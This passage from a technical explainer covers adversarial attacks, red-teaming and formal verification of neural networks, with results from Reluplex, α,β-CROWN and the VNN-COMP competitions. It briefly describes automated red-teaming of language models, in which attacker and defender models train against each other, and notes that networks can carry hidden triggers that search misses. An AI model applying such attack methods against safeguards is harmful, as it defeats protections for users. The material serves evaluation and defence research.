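The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had already played. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defended program's computing power, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. KataGo had learned to resist particular versions of the trap but not the general rule. To a human player, the new ring attacks differed little from the old ones and were no harder to avoid.

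### When a weak attack makes a defence look strong

During the nine rounds, some versions of KataGo seemed much more robust than others because the attackers trained against them won few games. The final attacker beat all of them. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training, much as a search of the example network stalls in the left quarter.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) is the best-known demonstration of this problem. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, for example by adding random changes or operations with no usable slope. The misclassified images still existed, but ordinary gradient search could not find them. The researchers designed attacks that worked around this, and defeated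 six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

Researchers therefore now expect an evaluation to include adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the finished defence. Replaying old attacks is not enough, as KataGo's perfect record against its original attacker showed. A good evaluation also uses several kinds of attack and reports how much effort went into each, so that readers can judge whether a stronger attempt would have succeeded.

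The choice of attack can change which defence looks better. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) compares two defences for the same language model under four attack methods. Under three of them, attacks succeeded 7% to 11% of the time against the first defence and 37% to 41% against the second. Under the fourth, the rates were 25.3% and 23.4%, so a tester who used only that method would have chosen the second defence.

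### Red-teaming language models

Red-teaming means trying to make a system misbehave, and developers of language models use both people and programs to do this. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated version, in which an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. The attacker finds a strategy, the defender learns to resist it, and the attacker moves on to another. Attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, but training them against several defenders at once made their strategies more varied.

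If the attacker succeeds less often during such training, the defender may have improved, or the attacker may have stopped finding new attacks. The developers therefore also tested the defender on attacks kept out of training, and its resistance to these also rose fairly steadily. This is better evidence of improvement than the attacker's success rate during training, although it covers only the kinds of attack in the test.

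The share of red-team attempts that succeed is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use, because attackers choose inputs that ordinary users would rarely send. It also depends on how many attempts had no chance of working or were nearly identical to others. The time or computing power needed for a first success is often more informative, since it indicates how hard an attack would be. But an attack can become much easier once somebody has succeeded. The ring attack on KataGo took about 2,200 GPU-days to discover, after which a strong player could learn it by studying the games.

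### What successful and failed searches prove

A failure found by a search disproves any claim that the searched region contains none. It also puts an upper limit on the network's robustness. If an altered image at distance 0.1 from the original fools a classifier, the classifier is not robust to all changes of that size. Similarly, Wang and colleagues describe their win rates as a lower bound on how badly KataGo can be exploited, because a better attacker might win more often.

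A search that finds no failures puts no bound on how likely a different search is to find one. Suppose an attack program makes 1,000 independent attempts and all of them fail. By the 3/n rule, the program's chance of success on its next attempt is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to this program, and another might succeed on its first attempt.

A failed search would be stronger evidence that no failure exists if the tester knew how often the search finds failures that do exist. In the example network, three quarters of all starting points lead to the maximum. If searches from ten random starts all failed to produce a y above 1.99, the tester could almost rule out such a value, because if one existed, all ten would miss it less than once in a million times. But the three-quarters figure comes from working out the gradient in every part of the square, which also gives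 the maximum without a search.

Nobody knows what fraction of a large network's failures a search finds. Testers can estimate it by planting failures in copies of the network and counting how many the search finds, or by running the search on networks small enough for a verifier to determine whether failures exist. Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a network can also contain a hidden trigger that no efficient search using only queries would find.

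## Proofs that cover every input in a region

In the example network, y never exceeds 2.5. No number of random tests or failed gradient searches can prove this, but a verifier can, because it uses the weights to derive limits that hold for every input pair in the square.

### The problem in symbols

Let f be the network, X the input region and P the condition on the outputs. The property to prove is

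for every x in X, P(f(x)) is true.

Research papers label the result SAT (satisfiable) if a counterexample exists and UNSAT if none does, so UNSAT means that the property holds.

Many verifiers turn this into a minimisation problem. An analyst can add the condition to the network as an extra output layer, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Beta-CROWN* (2021). In the example network, the new output is the margin 2.5 − y, and the property holds if its minimum over the region is at least 0. For a classifier, the margin is the correct label's score minus a rival label's score.

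Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the search for a violation is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. But a verifier can sometimes prove the property without finding the exact minimum margin. A lower bound of 0.1 is enough, even if the true minimum is 0.5.

### Intervals, lines and cases

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits that a network's values cannot exceed over an input region. Interval arithmetic is its simplest form. In the example network, both inputs lie between −1 and 1, so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, h1 and h2 lie between 0 and 2, so their sum y is at most 4. This bound is correct, but it does not settle whether y can exceed 2.5.

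The limit is too high because h1 equals 2 only at (1, 1) and h2 equals 2 only at (1, −1). Interval arithmetic keeps a separate range for each unit, so it doesn't capture that raising x2 increases one total and decreases the other.

The error tends to grow with each layer. Urban applies interval arithmetic to the toy runway network, with all six inputs between −1 and 1. The highest upper limit for any unit is 6.14 in the first hidden layer, 27.34 in the second, 162.18 in the third and 1,054.08 in the fourth. The property requires the difference between the two outputs to be positive, but the analysis only places it between −6,171 and 5,000. The analysis therefore raises an alarm, which may or may not correspond to a real fault.

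A tighter method encloses each ReLU between straight lines, which preserves its dependence on the inputs. If a unit's total z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the line through the two endpoints gives an upper limit:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For totals between −2 and 2, this is (z + 2)/2. The two units therefore satisfy

h1 ≤ (x1 + x2 + 2)/2

h2 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 2)/2

and adding them gives y ≤ x1 + 2, because x2 cancels. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 3. That is better than 4 but still above 2.5. Choosing a different line would not help, since any other straight line that stays above the ReLU from −2 to 2 is at least as high as this one at every point.

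The remaining error comes from the bend in the ReLU at zero. A verifier can remove this error by analysing the inputs for which a unit is on (its total is positive) separately from those for which it is off.

| First unit | Second unit | y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2 × x1 | 2 |
| On | Off | x1 + x2 | 2 |
| Off | On | x1 − x2 | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

These cases are the four quarters from the gradient search. Together they cover the whole square, so y is at most 2. Since y equals 2 at (1, 1), 2 is the exact maximum. The analysis proves that y never exceeds 2.5, and (1, 1) is a counterexample to the claim that y never exceeds 1.99.

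Verifiers save work by combining lines and cases in a procedure called branch and bound. Suppose the verifier first splits only on the first unit. If that unit is off, y equals h2, which interval arithmetic limits to 2, so this branch needs no further work. If it is on, the line for the second unit gives y ≤ 1.5 × x1 + 0.5 × x2 + 1, which can be as high as 3. The verifier then splits this branch on the second unit and gets a limit of 2 in both cases, so it has examined three final cases instead of four. In a large network, finishing branches early can save most of the work.

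### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off units, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved useful properties of networks this size, taken from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks have since become the standard test case for verifiers.

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft on how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. The original design looked up the advice in a table that needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory. Engineers replaced the table with 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which network is used. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction (θ), its heading relative to the aircraft's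 own (ψ), and the speeds of the two aircraft (v_own and v_int). Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

One of the properties, called φ3, is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. With distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second, the input region is

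1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

and the output condition is

y_clear > min(y_weak left, y_weak right, y_strong left, y_strong right).

Earlier certification work had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues proved φ3 for all of the infinitely many encounters in this region, on each of the 42 networks to which they applied it. The proofs took 7.8 hours in total and averaged about 11 minutes and 1,240 splits per network. The three networks they left out cover situations in which the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have at least 60 seconds before losing vertical separation.

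The Reluplex program extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding values that satisfy a set of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its incoming total and one for its output, and allows them to be temporarily inconsistent while it adjusts other values. It splits on a ReLU only after trying five times to fix the same inconsistency.

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. They ask whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All the variables start at 0. The algorithm raises the network's output to 0.5, then raises the first unit's output to match. That unit's total is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU rule, so the algorithm raises the total and the input to 0.5. The second unit's total becomes −0.5 and its output stays at 0. All the constraints now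 hold, so the algorithm has found a solution without any splits.

When Reluplex splits, the new constraint often narrows the limits on other units enough to fix them as on or off. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. If the limits on a variable become contradictory, the program can abandon a whole group of cases at once. Katz and colleagues tried five general-purpose solvers on eight simple queries, with a four-hour time limit. None solved more than three, while Reluplex solved all eight.

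Results for other properties were more mixed.

| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ1: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 hours |
| φ2: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
| φ7: the network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished | – |
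| φ8: when vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

The counterexample to φ8 confirmed a fault that engineers had also seen in simulations and planned to correct by retraining. The failures of φ2 turned out to be acceptable, so that specification was stricter than it needed to be. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn even when the intruder is far away.

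A proof of φ3 covers the advice at a single moment, so it does not show that aircraft following a sequence of such advice will avoid each other. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analyses the whole loop, including the aircraft's movements, and finds the prototype unsafe.

Conclusions about a network controlling a system also depend on how its surroundings are modelled. In *NNV*, Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied a network that controls a car's speed, to see whether the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead brakes. Using a simplified model of the cars' motion, they proved that it does if the car ahead starts at 29 to 30 metres per second. When they added a small friction term to the model, they found violations at every range of starting speeds they tried.

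### Mixed-integer programming

Instead of writing a special solver, an analyst can translate the network into a form that existing optimisation software accepts. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each ReLU by linear constraints and a switch, a, which must be 0 or 1. For a unit in the example network with total z and output h, the constraints are

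h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ 2a, h ≤ z + 2(1 − a).

If a is 1, the second and fourth constraints force h to equal z, so the unit is on. If a is 0, the first and third force h to equal 0, so it is off. The representation is exact, and the software searches through the switch settings.

To avoid trying every setting, the software first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two constraints then gives 2h ≤ z + 2, so h is at most (z + 2)/2, the same line as before. The initial limit on y is therefore 3, and fixing the switches reduces it to 2.

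A unit needs no switch if its total is always positive or always negative in the input region. Researchers call such a unit stable and any other unit unstable. Tjeng and colleagues used interval arithmetic to identify as many stable units as possible, and applied a slower, more precise method only to the rest. They verified properties of image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs, far more than earlier complete verifiers had handled.

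"Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming" considers all changes of up to 0.1 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, for one classifier of handwritten digits. It reports an adversarial example for 4.38% of the test images and a proof that none exists for the others. An attack could have given only a lower limit on this percentage, and an incomplete verifier only an upper limit, because such a verifier fails to prove that some robust images are robust.

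### Zonotopes and star sets

Abstract interpretation, a technique from the analysis of ordinary programs, follows a whole set of values through a network at once. The analyst describes the set of allowed inputs, then calculates for each layer a set containing every possible result. If the final set contains only permitted outputs, the property holds for every allowed input. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) identifies AI² as the first system to apply this technique to neural networks.

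Urban illustrates the method with a shopping bill of €14.20. Rounding each of the four prices up to a whole euro gives €16, and rounding up to the next half euro gives €15. Both totals are safe overestimates, but a shopper with €15 would need the finer rounding to be sure of having enough.

In a network, choosing a shape for the sets is the equivalent of rounding. Interval arithmetic uses boxes. A zonotope is a more flexible shape, made of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each scaled by a multiplier between −1 and 1. In the example network, x1 and x2 can be the multipliers, so a zonotope represents the totals x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 exactly, including the relationship between them.

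Applying a ReLU to a zonotope can produce a bent shape that is not a zonotope, so the analyst has to enclose the result in a new one. For totals between −2 and 2, the ReLU lies between the parallel lines z/2 and z/2 + 1. The analyst can therefore write h as z/2 + 1/2 + e/2, where e is a new multiple between −1 and 1. Adding the two units gives

y = x1 + 1 + e1/2 + e2/2

which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit is better than the one from interval arithmetic, but the lower limit is worse, since interval arithmetic shows that y is never negative.

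A star set is like a zonotope, except that the multiples must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. If an analyst cuts a star set where a unit switches on, the two halves are also star sets, so the calculation can continue exactly on each half. The analyst can also keep a single, slightly larger star set and accept an approximate result. In the vehicle model of *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025), a zonotope takes on the order of ten numbers to describe, and a star set takes on the order of 100,000.

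Tran and colleagues compared these methods on one desktop computer by checking property φ3 for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. All four methods in the table are sound in exact arithmetic.

| Method | Complete? | Networks on which it proved φ3 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | No | 2 | 3 seconds |
| Approximate star sets | No | 29 | 52 seconds |
| Exact star sets | Yes | 42 | 23 minutes |
| Reluplex | Yes | 42 | 7.9 hours |

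The two complete methods also showed that φ3 is false on the other three networks, the same number that Katz and colleagues had left out. The zonotope method was inconclusive on 40 of the 42 networks where φ3 is true. A reasonable strategy is therefore to try the fast method first and use a slower one only if the result is inconclusive.

### Bound propagation with branch and bound

The most successful recent verifiers use straight-line limits, as in the second calculation for the example network, and split into cases only when necessary. For deeper networks, a method called CROWN works backwards from the output. It writes the output in terms of the last hidden layer, replaces each ReLU in that layer with a straight-line limit, and repeats this for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain. These steps are matrix multiplications, which graphics processors perform quickly.

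CROWN also needs a line below each ReLU, and any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. In the example network, setting both slopes to 1 gives y ≥ 2 × x1, which can be as low as −2, while setting them to 0 gives y ≥ 0, the exact minimum. α-CROWN refines this by using gradients to adjust the slopes, much as an attacker uses them to adjust an input. Every setting gives a valid limit, so the limit still holds if the search stops early, though it may be looser.

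After splitting, a verifier also has to restrict each case to the inputs where it applies, or its bounds can be too loose. When both units are on, y equals 2 × x1, which has a minimum of −2 over the whole square. But both units are on only where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0, and the minimum there is 0. Earlier verifiers handled such conditions by solving a separate linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) for every case, which was slow.

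Wang and colleagues developed β-CROWN to include the conditions in the fast calculation. For the case above, it would take the minimum over the square of

2 × x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

where β1 and β2 are adjustable numbers of at least 0. Wherever both units are on, the subtracted terms are not negative, so this expression is never greater than y and its minimum is a valid lower limit. With both numbers at 0, the limit is −2. With both at 1, x1 and x2 cancel and the limit is 0, which is exact.

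On image-classification benchmarks, β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. It became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the annual verification contest in 2021. Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete. Adding branch and bound makes it complete for ReLU networks, because splitting on every unstable unit leaves only linear cases. If a user stops the program early, the weakest bound among the unfinished cases still holds for the whole region.

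A verifier can also tighten the limits by considering several units together. In the example network, h1 + h2 is at most x1 + 1 everywhere in the square, which gives the exact maximum of 2 without any splitting. No combination of separate lines for the two units can achieve this. Calculating joint limits for every group of units takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, calculate them only for a few units that seem likely to matter. They choose these units with the same rules of thumb that verifiers use to decide where to split. With this method added, an existing verifier, Marabou, solved 49% more queries about small digit classifiers.

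Linear bounds can now cover large networks without splitting. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, computed them for an image classifier with 13.6 million units. But such bounds may be too loose to prove a property.

### What makes the number of cases grow

Verification time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number of units. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the running time of Tjeng and colleagues' verifier grows exponentially with the number of unstable ReLUs. A large network may therefore be easier to verify over a tiny region in which nearly all its units are stable than a small network is over a wide region.

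Enlarging the region can make a proof much harder, as results on the ACAS Xu networks show. Katz and colleagues proved in 6 seconds that one network's advice stays the same for all changes of up to 0.01 to a particular input. Proving the same for changes of up to 0.1 took about four hours. Reluplex could not settle property φ7, whose region includes every direction, every relative heading and distances from 0 to 60,760 feet.

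Loose limits also add cases, because they make stable units appear unstable. In one experiment, Tjeng and colleagues calculated the limits for all possible images instead of only those close to the image they were checking. The average number of cases per image rose from about 2 to 650, and the average search time rose from 0.08 to 56 seconds.

A verifier can also split the input region instead of the units. Dividing the example network's square into 16 smaller squares, each 0.5 wide, lets interval arithmetic alone prove that y is at most 2.5. For instance, in the small square where x1 lies between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between 0 and 0.5, the two totals are at most 1.5 and 1. The highest limit on y in any of the 16 squares is 2.5. Proving that y is at most 2.01 would take 40,000 equal squares.

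This approach works well for networks with few inputs. In Tran and colleagues' comparison, ReluVal, a verifier that splits the input region, settled φ3 on all 45 ACAS Xu networks in 7 minutes. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Dividing each pixel's range into four parts, as in the example, would produce about 10^472 boxes for a 28-by-28-pixel image.

The number of cases can grow so fast that completeness is often of limited practical use. With a time limit, a complete verifier leaves some queries unanswered, as an incomplete one does, but a user can settle more of them by giving the complete verifier more time.

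### Why softmax and attention are harder

Language models use functions that are harder to bound than ReLUs. One is softmax, which turns a list of scores s1, ..., sn into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight for score si is

e^si / (e^s1 + ... + e^sn).

Bollig calls softmax a global function because each output depends on all the inputs, whereas a ReLU's output depends only on its own input. Suppose there are two scores, s1 and s2, each between −1 and 1. The first softmax output is e^s1/(e^s1 + e^s2). If an analyst calculates separate intervals for the numerator and denominator, the upper limit on this output is 3.69, although no softmax output can exceed 1. Rewriting the fraction as 1/(1 + e^(s2 − s1)) gives the true range, 0.12 to 0.88.

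A similar problem arises when the network uses the weights. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, attention layers use softmax weights to average information from different parts of the text. If the network averages the values 10 and 20 with the two weights above, the result must lie between 11.2 and 18.8. If the analyst keeps a separate interval for each weight and ignores that the weights add up to 1, the limits become 3.6 and 26.4. In a real attention layer, the values also vary with the input, as do the pairs of numbers that the network multiplies to calculate the scores. The verifier therefore has to bound products of changing quantities, and errors from one layer carry over to the next.

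Splitting also helps less with softmax than with ReLUs. Once a verifier has fixed a ReLU as on or off, the unit is exactly linear. Softmax stays curved however finely the verifier divides its inputs, so linear bounds on it become tighter but never exact. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes smooth functions as at least as hard to verify as ReLUs. Shmuel and Katz note that researchers have split successfully on functions other than ReLUs. So verification of such networks is possible, but a complete answer is harder to guarantee.

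### Training a network to be easier to verify

Developers can also make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. Ordinary training reduces the error on each example, while robust training aims to reduce the worst error that any allowed small change to the example could cause. Calculating that worst error exactly would mean solving a verification problem at every training step, and Tjeng and colleagues distinguish two substitutes. Adversarial training uses the worst error that an attack finds, which may be too low. Certified training uses an upper limit from a method such as bound propagation, which may be too high but covers every allowed change.

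Certified training favours weights that make the limits tight, which usually means fewer unstable units, but the network may fit the data less well. Suppose a developer replaced the example network with one that computes ReLU(2 × x1). Interval arithmetic would immediately give its exact maximum, 2. The new network agrees with the old one in the left and right quarters of the square but gives wrong answers in the top and bottom quarters. At (0, 1), for example, it returns 0 instead of 1.

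Certified training lowers accuracy a little on handwritten digits and a lot on photographs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, ordinary networks label more than 95% of new pictures correctly. Networks with certified training against changes of up to 8 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale have typically labelled only about half of new, unaltered pictures correctly, and verifiers could prove robustness for about a third of the pictures. Certified training does not guarantee robustness for new pictures, so a developer still has to run the verifier on each one.

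## What verifiers have proved, and where their verdicts were wrong

Since 2020, an annual competition called VNN-COMP has run verifiers on the same networks with the same time limits. Its results show what the verifiers can prove and, less directly, how often they are wrong.

### Rules of the competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven programs that competed on 16 main benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related tasks, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours. The programs ran on rented computers of equal cost, and each team had to fix its program's settings before the organisers published the final tasks.

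A program earned 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample. It earned nothing if it ran out of time, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, guessing raises the expected score only if more than about 94% of the guesses are right.

For most tasks, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a "holds" verdict (a claim that the property is true) earns full points, even if it is false, unless a rival submits a working counterexample.

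### Results in 2025 and 2026

The 2026 edition had 13 programs and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN, the bound-propagation verifier that won in 2021, came first in both years.

| Program | Tasks solved in 2025 (of 2,699) | Tasks solved in 2026 (of 3,373) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 3,164 |
| Vibecheck | – | 3,108 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 2,679 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 2,637 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 1,776 |
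| SuperSimple | – | 1,551 |
| SobolBox | 1,439 | 559 |

α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the tasks in 2025 and 94% in 2026. The tasks changed between the years, so the small drop does not mean that the program got worse. The totals also depend heavily on one benchmark, safeNLP, which has 1,080 tasks about very small text classifiers. Without it, α,β-CROWN's shares are 92% and 91%.

SuperSimple indicates how much of this a non-specialist could achieve. It searches for a counterexample by projected gradient descent, then tries bound propagation without splitting into cases. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but produced only 544 proofs, 27% as many. For these tasks, a simple program could find most of the failures, but most proofs required a much more elaborate one.

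Vibecheck came second in its first year. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the established methods, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Verifiers have also become much faster. In 2017, Reluplex ran for 110 hours on one ACAS Xu property without finishing. In 2026, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu tasks, which cover ten properties, within a limit of 116 seconds per task.

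### The size of verified networks

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters (weights and biases). Verifiers have not proved anything about how it classifies images in general. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | False | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
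| Generator of road images, joined to a network that judges them | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Aircraft taxiing controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| safeNLP text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

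The VGG16 benchmark has only 18 tasks. In the easiest, only one pixel of a photograph may change, so most of the network's units can hardly vary. Other tasks allow more pixels to change, up to the whole picture. Each proof shows that one photograph keeps its label under one set of small changes.

The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 tasks unsettled. In these tasks, every colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel picture may change by one step on the 0–255 scale. α,β-CROWN's developers had already simplified the transformers to make them verifiable. The simplified models have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they classify only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

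Another program, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 of the transformer tasks. This may be a real advance, but if the proofs were wrong, the competition could not have shown it. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all pictures for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues note that the remaining tasks may not reveal unsound verifiers. A program that always answered "holds" would probably have got the same score. On a benchmark of larger image classifiers that does include false properties, ACT proved 35 properties and α,β-CROWN 127. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other benchmarks.

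For some networks, verifiers have found counterexamples but no proofs. One benchmark tests whether road-sign classifiers keep their answers when an image changes slightly. The classifiers have roughly 1 to 2 million parameters, and most of their weights are restricted to 1 and −1, which makes them small enough for cheap hardware. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 tasks, and no program proved any of the other nine.

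Verifying a network can take a long time even when it was trained to be verifiable. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with recent certified-training methods and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 tasks, but the verifier did not finish 2,994 of them. One of the networks classified 85.4% of unaltered pictures correctly. The verifier proved robustness for 60.3% of the pictures and timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share of robust pictures could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%.

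### Controllers and steering

A proof about a controller can establish more about safety than a proof about an image classifier, because it concerns what a machine will do. The controllers in the competition also have few inputs, so a proof can cover a wide range of situations.

The quadrotor tasks concern stability, which engineers prove with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that must decrease at every step until the aircraft settles. The verifier has to show that it does so throughout a given range of positions and speeds. The controller, the Lyapunov function and a model of the aircraft's motion are all small networks, joined into one. The motion model is trained to imitate a two-dimensional quadrotor, so the proofs apply to the real aircraft only as far as that model is accurate.

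Most specifications cover small boxes around examples, but those in the cersyve benchmark cover every state that a simulated machine can be in, within fixed limits. Each network includes a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that no state marked safe breaks the safety rules, and that a machine in such a state will remain in states marked safe. In 2026, three programs settled all 12 tasks, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

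The aircraft taxiing tasks come closest to end-to-end steering, in which a network turns camera images directly into steering commands. Because a specification over raw images would have to define which possible images show a taxiway, the researchers joined the controller to a second network that generates runway images from four numbers. Two give the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, and the other two represent variation in the surroundings. The verifier can then cover every combination of the four numbers within a range.

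A successful proof shows that the steering command stays close to the output of a simple formula. Engineers could then use the formula in place of the network to work out whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images with a wet surface or the effects of a dirty lens, the controller may fail in either condition without contradicting the proof.

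### The distance from a chatbot or an agent

Of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP comes closest to testing a safety property of a chatbot. It has two classifiers. One detects when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully, and the other deals with medical queries. A separate language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. For each test sentence, the researchers generated rewordings and found the smallest box that contained the lists for all of them. The classifier must give the same answer everywhere in the box.

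These classifiers failed on 662 of the 1,080 boxes, even though their developers had trained them to resist attacks. A failure may occur at a point that doesn't correspond to any real sentence, and a proof doesn't apply if a user phrases the question in a way that falls outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier, or anything the chatbot writes after the classifier runs.

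A proof about a chatbot's answers would be much harder. A language model with 7 billion parameters is about 100,000 times the size of the transformers in the competition. It also runs once for every word or part of a word it produces, and each result becomes part of the next input, whereas an image classifier runs once per image. A proof about an agent that browses websites or edits files would also need a model of those websites or files, just as a proof about a quadrotor needs a model of its motion. And a property such as "never helps with a crime" has no agreed mathematical form.

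### Sampling against proof

SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 competition, used sampling instead of attempting proofs, which allows a direct comparison between sampling and verification. With only black-box access to a network, it runs the network on inputs spread evenly over the region, then searches near those that gave the highest and lowest outputs for more extreme ones. If the range of outputs it has found contains no violation, it reports that the property holds. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

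Kaulen and colleagues scored the same runs under two rules, and the number of errors differed greatly.

| Program | Errors under the exact rule | Errors with a small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

An error in this table is either a "holds" verdict that another verifier refuted or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. Under the exact rule, a counterexample was valid only if it broke the specification when the organisers ran it on their own computer. The second rule also accepted counterexamples that fell short of breaking it by up to one millionth. The organisers added this tolerance because some counterexamples worked on one kind of hardware and failed on another.

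The change affected only "holds" verdicts. Each program received credit for the same number of counterexamples under both rules, but under the tolerance some of those counterexamples overturned 433 verdicts from other programs. SobolBox had given 382 of those verdicts, all on safeNLP.

On that benchmark, the exact rule counted 795 of SobolBox's "holds" verdicts as correct. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 tasks and found that the property held in 433. If its counterexamples are right, at least 362 of those 795 verdicts were wrong, and the figure of 55 errors is far too low.

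The figure of 437 may be slightly too high. If a property holds by less than one millionth, a false counterexample can pass the second test. The two errors counted against PyRAT, for example, could be correct proofs of properties that only just hold.

Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, can be used to check the rules because its designers knew the answers. In 2025, each of its 50 tasks had a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof had to be false. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. The exact rule gave full points for all 30, while the rule with the tolerance identified all of them as wrong.

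SobolBox did much better on networks with few inputs. It correctly reported that 118 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties hold, and it made only one error on that benchmark. It also gave the correct verdict on all 60 aircraft taxiing tasks. The networks in these two benchmarks have four or five inputs, so a sampler can cover the region fairly densely. With 30 inputs, as in safeNLP, dividing each input's range in half produces about a billion boxes, and a sampler can visit only a tiny fraction of them.

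The remaining errors are less informative. On a benchmark of logic puzzles written as networks, SobolBox made 33 errors but received no credit for any "holds" verdict, although half the properties were true. This suggests that the errors were faulty counterexamples rather than false claims of safety. For 2026, the developer improved the search, and SobolBox made only two errors. It received credit for 204 "holds" verdicts, nearly all on networks with two to five inputs and none on safeNLP.

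### How the 2026 rules changed the count

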